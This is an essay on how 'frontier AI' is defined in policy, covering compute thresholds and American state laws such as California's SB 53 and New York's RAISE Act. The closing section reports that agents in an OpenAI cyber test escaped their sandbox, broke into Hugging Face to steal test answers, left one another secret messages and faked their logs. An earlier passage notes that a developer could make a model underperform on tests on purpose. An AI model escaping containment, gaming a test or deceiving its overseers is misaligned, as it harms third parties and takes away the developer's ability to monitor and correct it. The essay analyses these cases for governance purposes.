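In 2023, the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop. A few wealthy organisations built them, and many smaller companies built products on them. A government with a small team of experts could therefore examine a handful of models and find problems that would otherwise spread to thousands of products. A narrow category also leaves out universities and small companies. Anderljung and colleagues argued that small companies would even benefit, because they could build on a leading model with more confidence if its developer had already dealt with the risks.

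This case depends on two conditions that its proponents stated. One is that highly capable models remain expensive to build. If millions of people could build them, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to strengthen defences against misuse. The other is that rules for frontier AI are only one part of policy, and the proponents wrote that governments should also urgently address the risks of current systems.

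### The colonial metaphor

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called on people to reject the term. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, traced the metaphor's history. In 1893, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner explained American life through the settlement of the West, where white men could supposedly win wealth and standing by their own efforts. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick instead described the frontier as one group's justification for subjugating another.

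Sanders and Schneier fear that people will again treat the idea of a frontier as permission to break rules. In the California gold rush, miners trespassed on public land and could still claim the minerals they found and even the water. They argue that AI companies have similarly trained models on copyrighted material without settled legal grounds and hoped that the law would not catch up. They also point out that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process data that included graphic violence and abuse.

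None of this shows that the word causes the conduct. A company has a commercial reason to use free text and cheap labour whatever people call its models. Sanders and Schneier describe Uber and Airbnb as ignoring local laws in the same spirit, and neither company needed the phrase "frontier AI" to do so. Others have used the metaphor for different purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation defends civil liberties online, and Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier" to argue for regulation. The experiments on crime metaphors found at most a modest effect on readers, and Sanders and Schneier do not test the frontier metaphor. Still, anyone choosing a new term could easily avoid its associations. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* suggests "highly capable foundation model" as an alternative, which does not evoke empty land waiting for settlers.

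### Did the leading companies name their own category?

Shortly before the summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked for his source, because the first proper definition he could find was in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The evidence does not support Stilgoe's claim that OpenAI coined the term, since people were using it in 2018. But OpenAI's staff did help define it. Of the paper's 24 authors, four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two gave Google DeepMind and one gave Microsoft. OpenAI also published the paper on its website.

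Stilgoe's complaint about the agenda doesn't depend on who coined the phrase. The Forum's founders defined a category by their lead over everyone else, limited membership to companies inside it, and offered to work with policymakers on safety. By calling its product a "frontier model", a company also advertises its quality, whereas calling it "high-risk" would admit to a problem.

Anderljung and colleagues saw part of this danger. Regulators need expertise that the leading companies have, so they may favour those companies, and a licensing system could concentrate power in the few companies that hold licences. They recommended institutions that can resist private interests, and detailed advice from academia and civil society before governments adopted any of the proposals. Exempting small developers would also make it harder for leading companies to use the rules against newcomers, though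 it would not help a challenger just big enough to lose the exemption.

Other critics said that the summit took attention away from harms that people were already suffering. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made this argument in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He also called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron because of what engineers call the curse of flexibility, in which software that can do too much becomes so complex that nobody understands it well enough to vouch for it. The phrase is also close to a contradiction under the researchers' definition, which covers models that could pose severe risks, but not under the summit's, since the best model of the day might be harmless. Because complexity can be a problem in models of any size, Dobbe wanted governments to apply safety methods from aviation and nuclear energy to all of them.

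*Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead. It recommends being humble about predictions and considering only futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. This answers critics who regard the risks as science fiction, but not those who worry about where money and expertise go.

Britain's funding record suggests that the word "frontier" did not make the difference. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce about five months before adding "frontier" to its name. The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, also had bias in its remit until 2025.

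The *International AI Safety Report* gives the critics better evidence. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cited the Bletchley Declaration, narrowed the focus to risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities", and left out all four. They kept some harms that are already happening, including scams and fake sexual images, and they wanted to complement a United Nations panel that considers broader concerns. But here the idea of a frontier did help determine which harms a large group of experts examined. How much readers lose depends on how well the UN panel covers the omitted topics.

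### A broader frontier in 2026

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) shows how far the term has spread since Bletchley. Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had questioned Stilgoe's claim, led the work for an AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff. The contributors included foreign organisations such as the British Standards Institution, and also Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, so companies had a part in this definition too. The findings do not represent the official position of any of these organisations or of any country.

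Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by capability and set no fixed threshold for training compute or parameter count. They include the leading specialised models, which Anderljung and colleagues and the British government had excluded. They also include agents, teams of agents and robots built on leading models. They do not make danger a condition in their glossary definition, but they say elsewhere that such systems may create major risks that people cannot fully anticipate. They exclude military uses from their study, though they recognise that these carry risks.

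Although this category is wide, they treat crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, because all three already cause damage. They also discuss slower effects on jobs and education. They recommend assessing catastrophic risks in advance, since nobody understands well what could trigger them.

Qiao and colleagues' boundary moves with the setting as well as with technical progress. It can shift when people give a system new tools or permissions, or use it in a new environment. An agent with access to a company's payment system can do more damage than the same model in a chat window, a difference that a ranking of models misses. A movable boundary suits a survey of risks, which can cover whatever its writers consider relevant. But a company facing fines would need to know which new tool or permission would bring its product under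 the rules, and Qiao and colleagues do not specify this.

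## Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels wanted to identify models that could do great harm. Nobody could measure that directly, so they set their first exact thresholds for the most capable models using a proxy, the number of operations used in training. They chose this measure because a company knows it from its own records, and it stays the same whatever tools or permissions users add later.

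### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) connects compute to risk through a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. More compute lowers loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier because people can misuse them in more ways and rely on them more. The link between compute and loss is the best established, and researchers call its regular patterns scaling laws. Loss tracks capability less closely, and capability tracks risk less closely still, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

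They still prefer training compute for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the figure before training and calculate it before release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. The figure also rises with cost, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. At 2024 prices, they estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million. The measure is also hard to cheat, because a developer who uses less compute with the same method gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer can make a model do badly on a test without making it less able.

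*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that governments can detect, count and restrict access to computing hardware, and that few companies make it. None of this is true of algorithms, which people can send by email.

### Working out the figure

For language models, engineers use a simple estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

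| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Training compute (6ND) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| A medium-sized model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below both thresholds |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above the European threshold (10²⁵), below the American one (10²⁶) |

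The multiplier of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a usual range of five to eight. Across that range, Llama 3.1's training compute would be between 3.2 and 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so its legal position would not change. The medium-sized model would need about 24 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 such chips a week. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a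 factor of 1.4 on average. It suggests that companies report both.

A factor of 1.4 matters little when the thresholds are ten times apart, but the choice of which parameters to count can matter more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, counts only the parameters active for each token when comparing them with the European threshold. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active at a time, trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 9 × 10²⁴ operations if only active parameters are counted, just under the threshold, and 9 × 10²⁵ if all are. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the chips perform, but counting this way lets a developer add idle parameters without moving closer to the threshold.

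Experts have also changed their minds about which stages of training to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek then devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to later training to improve the model's reasoning. In 2025, the European study, which Heim co-authored, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters.

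Regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own calculation of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures from the companies and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Where 10²⁶ came from

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about any model they were training with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected its parameters from theft, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Anderljung and colleagues had used 10²⁶ as an example threshold three months earlier, in the paper that defined frontier AI for policymakers.

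No known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, and by July 2024 no company had officially reported a model that had. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found no justification for 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ in any of the policies that used them. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had earlier co-authored a paper with Anderljung.

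Heim and Koessler say the American threshold was meant for future models. A regulator who believes no existing model is dangerous, but the next ones might be, has a reason to set the threshold just above the existing ones. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by a later estimate. But the same reasoning would have supported 5 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁶ equally well, and 10²⁶ was probably chosen because a round power of ten is convenient.

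President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several American states have since put its figure into their laws. Hooker thinks the order's numbers probably influenced the European debate, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said they had huge "signaling power". Experts still have not settled on a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

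### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. It estimated that two of them had taken more than 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Claude figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true one could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. The list includes no models from the past year, so the number of models above 10²⁵ must be higher today.

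Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision. When developers gave too little information, it often estimated a language model's compute from its scores on standard tests, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases. Outsiders therefore often have to infer compute from the capability it was supposed to indicate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. The 6ND estimate needs both numbers, so inferring compute from capability is getting harder to avoid.

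Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in three scenarios. The scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many compete near the top.

| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. These totals grow quickly because models are never removed from the count and because the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 20 months. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed only seven models as frontier in May 2026.

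Whether this growth is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. If every model above 10²⁶ is dangerous, each of 200 such models needs its own precautions, and a regulator who raises the threshold to save work is accepting more danger. If the threshold is meant to pick out the newest models for study, it has to rise as they use more compute. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advised the EU to raise it to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's median projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed even that threshold by the start of 2027.

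### How the proxy fails

Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Hooker found that the average daily best score on one public leaderboard, among models with up to 13 billion parameters, rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to ability, but the compute estimate depends on training tokens as well as parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes as much compute as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion. None of Hooker's examples is on Epoch AI's list, so they do not show a model below 10²⁵ operations overtaking the ones above it.

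Distillation can produce a capable model below the threshold more directly. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student learns much of what the teacher can do with a fraction of the compute. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* warns that two models with identical capabilities may therefore fall under different rules. Counting the teacher's compute would help, but it is difficult to do. Under Erben and colleagues' proposed method, a developer would count it if the teacher supplied a probability for each possible next word during training, but would generally leave it out if the teacher generated a set of texts that could train any model.

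Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, either to reason through more steps or to write several answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, but notes that a model like GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computing. A threshold that included this computing would depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer cannot know before release. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the European rule, the American order and the emerging British approach all left this computing out.

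Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With such improvements, the medium-sized model in the table, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would perform like one trained with between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler reply that larger models benefit from the same improvements, some of which work better on them, so the ranking of models changes little. That is a good reply if the threshold is meant to find the leading models, but not if it is meant to find models that can help make a weapon, because improvements to larger models don't make the smaller one less dangerous.

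Compute is an even worse guide to the danger of specialised models. Tools for tasks such as predicting protein shapes need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and researchers know little about how their abilities grow with scale. Setting a separate threshold for them is hard, as the biological threshold in Biden's order shows. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold, although Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. Because the threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, a developer could also have avoided it by keeping such data under half of the total.

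The proxy can also cover models it was not meant for. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list generate video. They may produce convincing fakes, but that has little to do with the weapons and cyberattacks that worried the order's supporters. Hooker adds that supporting more languages tends to require more compute, so a threshold may penalise developers who serve speakers of many languages.

### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

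Because of these failures, Hooker calls today's compute thresholds "shortsighted" and predicts that they will probably not reduce risk. A fixed number makes sense for something stable, such as a baby's birth weight, but the relationship between compute and performance changes every year. To choose the number well, lawmakers would need to know at what scale a dangerous ability appears. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but they predict most specific abilities poorly. Coding skill has grown fairly predictably with compute, but many other skills have grown erratically. Hooker also objects that a threshold only future models can reach doesn't address the risks of the models people already use.

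Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The European Union defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with the median. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also suggested that policymakers use dynamic thresholds. Cohere builds models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but that doesn't weaken the technical objections.

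One problem with a percentile is that the number of models it covers depends on which models regulators rank. Five to ten percent of 60 notable models is three to six, but the same share of the 3,700 models in Epoch AI's database is 185 to 370. Like the relative definitions of frontier AI, a percentile would also pick out some models even in a year when none was dangerous, and developers could not tell in advance whether it would cover a model.

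Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. They agree that a model's danger cannot be judged from its compute, and would use compute only as an initial filter. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the results determine which precautions it needs. Other regulators also work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to report and test it, but the model would not be banned.

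This is a convincing answer to the complaint about over-inclusion, but less so to the one about under-inclusion, because a second stage can clear a harmless model that the filter caught but can't find a dangerous one that it missed. Heim and Koessler expect the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. But they concede that it isn't obvious which way to move the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute then produces the same danger, but also a reason to raise it, since the rules would otherwise cover many more small developers.

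### What the alternatives get wrong

Capability tests are closer than training compute to what lawmakers care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A distilled model that scored well would meet that definition, however little compute it had taken. But a developer can run the tests only after training has begun, and the tests can miss abilities. According to Heim and Koessler, proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A company could also choose tests that suit it, or make its model underperform on purpose.

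Revenue is easier to check than compute, and a revenue test spares small companies, but revenue reflects the developer's size rather than the model's capabilities. A start-up may have a very capable model and few customers. California's law applies its strictest rules only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

Some companies' safety policies use "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, 5 × 10²⁵ operations with that method count as 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now because there is no agreed way to measure the improvement in algorithms.

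Four imaginary models show how the rules go wrong:

- A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It can help a novice make a weapon.
- A company with $5 billion in revenue distils a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It can do the same.
- The same company trains a harmless film generator with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- A university with no revenue from AI trains a tool with 10²² operations that can design dangerous viruses.

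| Rule | Dangerous models it covers | Dangerous models it misses | Covers the film generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Start-up's model | Distilled model, virus tool | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | Distilled model | Start-up's model, virus tool | Yes |
| Both compute and revenue | None | All three | Yes |
| Either compute or revenue | Start-up's model, distilled model | Virus tool | Yes |
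| High score on general tests | Start-up's model, distilled model | Virus tool | No |
| Tests for help with weapons | All three, if the tests work | None, if the tests work | No |

These cases show which errors are possible, not how common they are. A rule with two conditions exempts more models than a rule with one, both harmless and dangerous. The weapons tests do best in the table only on the assumption that someone runs them on every model, including the university's. Such tests need experts and take a lot of work, so a regulator still has to decide which models to test first.

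For general-purpose models, compute can help with that choice even below the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, to catch developers who report too little. The same check would also find efficient or distilled models from honest developers that match the ones above the threshold. It would miss the virus tool, which would do badly on general tests. A government worried about such tools needs a separate rule based on what they can design.

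## "Frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" in American law

American lawmakers have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations since 2023, but they have repeatedly changed the conditions attached to it. One version added a minimum cost, another also covered cheaper models that performed as well, and the current state laws include a revenue test for developers. Each change brought different models or companies under the rules. The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which harms the largest developers must plan for, and the definition of "critical safety incident" determines what developers must report. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and a California official said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

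### From an executive order to a veto

President Biden's 2023 order applied to the "dual-use foundation model", meaning one that people could use for harmful as well as useful purposes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows that the order defined the term twice. The first definition required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at tasks that "pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make weapons. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model, so the definition covered what it could do if those safeguards failed.

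To apply this definition, an official had to judge how dangerous a model was. The order required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until the department did so, the order used the compute thresholds as a temporary definition, which did not mention danger.

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to "covered models". The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second condition would have covered efficient models trained with less compute. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers removed that condition and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

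The final version changed an "or" to an "and". The May version was meant to include capable models that were cheap to train, while the change was meant to avoid covering too many models once computing became cheaper. The cost condition would have excluded nothing at first, because 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the minimum cost.

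The bill would have required developers to determine whether their products could lead to mass death, hire outside auditors every year, and maintain a way to shut their models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold and an added test of company size. His first objection applies at least as well to that law.

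### One definition inside another

That law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener also wrote. It took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) builds its scope from three definitions, each narrower than the last:

- A foundation model is an AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
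- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later changes.
- A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

The first definition excludes some models that a compute threshold alone would cover. A model that can only generate films might not count as a foundation model, however much compute its training used. The other two definitions determine a company's duties.

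| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Has trained only models at or below 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Any frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers |
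| Large frontier developer | All of the above; publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk; publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model; send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months; give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |

Under the act, the state can fine only large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations must report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine for failing to report one.

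Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million late in the process, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for members before a vote. Three trade associations objected that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They quoted the expert group Newsom had convened after his veto. The group had warned that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek, and catch large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. Anthropic supported the bill and agreed with exempting smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models.

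The compute threshold resolves the experts' second worry, because a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the act unless it trains a frontier model. It does not resolve the first, and the legislature acknowledged in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that this may require another law.

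The trade associations also wanted the bill to address companies that modify someone else's model. The final text counts compute from both the original training run and any later changes toward a model's total. But it defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. On the most natural reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model is not a frontier developer.

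### How New York came to use California's words

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, describes the new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's.

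The original act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amendments widened the law by removing the minimum cost and narrowed it by dropping distilled models.

Two hypothetical general-purpose models show how much the successive texts differ. The first takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train but costs only $60 million, because computing prices have fallen. The second is distilled from a frontier model that cost $200 million to train. Distilling it takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations and costs $15 million, and it performs as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10²⁶ operations.

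| Text | Which models it covers | Large, cheap model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, temporary definition (2023) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10²⁶, or equal performance | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, final version | Above 10²⁶ and above $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 (2025) | Foundation models above 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered |
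| RAISE Act, original (2025) | Above 10²⁶ and above $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, amended (2026) | Foundation models above 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered |

All six texts use the same threshold, 10²⁶. Someone who knew only that number could not tell which of the two models a given text covered. The amendment also removed the part of the New York definition that made up for a known weakness of compute thresholds.

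New York also changed which companies count as large. Originally, a company had to have spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. The new test is California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. A start-up that had spent $150 million on compute, most of it on one frontier model, and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the first test but not under the second.

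The amendments also changed what the law requires of covered developers. The first version prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an independent audit every year. The amendments removed both provisions. Some provisions are still stricter than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, a repeated violation can cost $3 million, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

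Illinois has since enacted SB 315, whose definition of a frontier model also matches California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Common wording makes compliance cheaper for a company that operates in every state, but it also means that a harm or model missing from California's definition is probably missing from the others.

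### What counts as a catastrophe

California defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. New York adopted the same definition. Its original act had set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100 people.

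"Property" includes intangible property, so the theft of $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency could be large enough. A fall in share prices could not, because California's act excludes any loss in the value of equity. The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
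- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act makes three exclusions. A developer need not count information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so it cannot rely on the fact that a competitor's chatbot gives the same information. It is unclear whether this exclusion applies when every fact is public but only the model assembles them into a usable plan. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would presumably cover a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model. Finally, it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

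Here are three invented harms, each with more than 50 deaths.

| Harm | Single incident? | One of the listed acts? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice follows a frontier model's unpublished expert instructions and releases a nerve agent, killing 60 people | Yes | Yes, help with a weapon | Yes |
| Criminals direct a frontier model step by step in a cyberattack on a city's water supply, and 200 people die | Yes | Probably not, because people supervised the attack | Probably not |
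| 300 hospitals use a sepsis program built on a frontier model; it misses cases, and 2,000 patients die over a year | Probably not | No | No |

Surprisingly, if a person directs the model, help with a nerve agent counts but help with a cyberattack, such as the water attack, apparently does not. California's attorney general could argue that supervision by criminals is not "meaningful", or that the model evaded its developer's control if the criminals used a jailbreak. Neither argument is certain to succeed. The act's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that concerned the legislature, without any condition about human supervision. So the manifest concept includes the water attack, but the operative one probably doesn't. Companies may still plan for such attacks, as Anthropic does with its cybersecurity safeguards, but the legal duty to have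 a framework doesn't clearly require them to.

The sepsis program causes ten times as many deaths as the water attack but is further from meeting the definition. A missed diagnosis is not murder or assault, and the program is doing what its users asked, but doing it badly. Other law applies, including medical regulation and the right to sue. The Center for Data Innovation defends this division, arguing that frontier laws should stay narrow because discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong under rules about how people use a system, which Colorado, Illinois and California already have. That is a good reason not to put every harm into one statute. But "catastrophic" then describes how a harm happens as much as how large it is, and a reader who knows only the ordinary meaning would not expect it to exclude 2,000 deaths.

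SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition to protect whistleblowers. Safety staff at a frontier developer can report catastrophic dangers from any foundation model, including one below the compute threshold, whereas the developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models.

### The break-in that California did not count

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that harm has happened: someone obtains or alters a frontier model's parameters and this leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a loss of control causes death or injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

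*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the list to an incident from that summer. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had turned off the usual safeguards and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. Agents built on the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

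Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought its first condition was arguable, because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The second was arguably met, since the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to produce deception. They thought the third was the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

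At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger and Snow's answer harder to defend. Even without this evidence, one could argue that an unsupervised cyberattack by agents that have escaped their developer's control is itself evidence of greater catastrophic risk, because the definition lists both kinds of behaviour.

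An earlier draft of the act might have covered the break-in. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments in September 2025 limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If loss of control had counted without an injury, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. Ten months later, the added words affected what the state was entitled to know. This is good evidence that a definition can have effects of its own, since officials applied the text even though the event was the sort that had worried the act's supporters.

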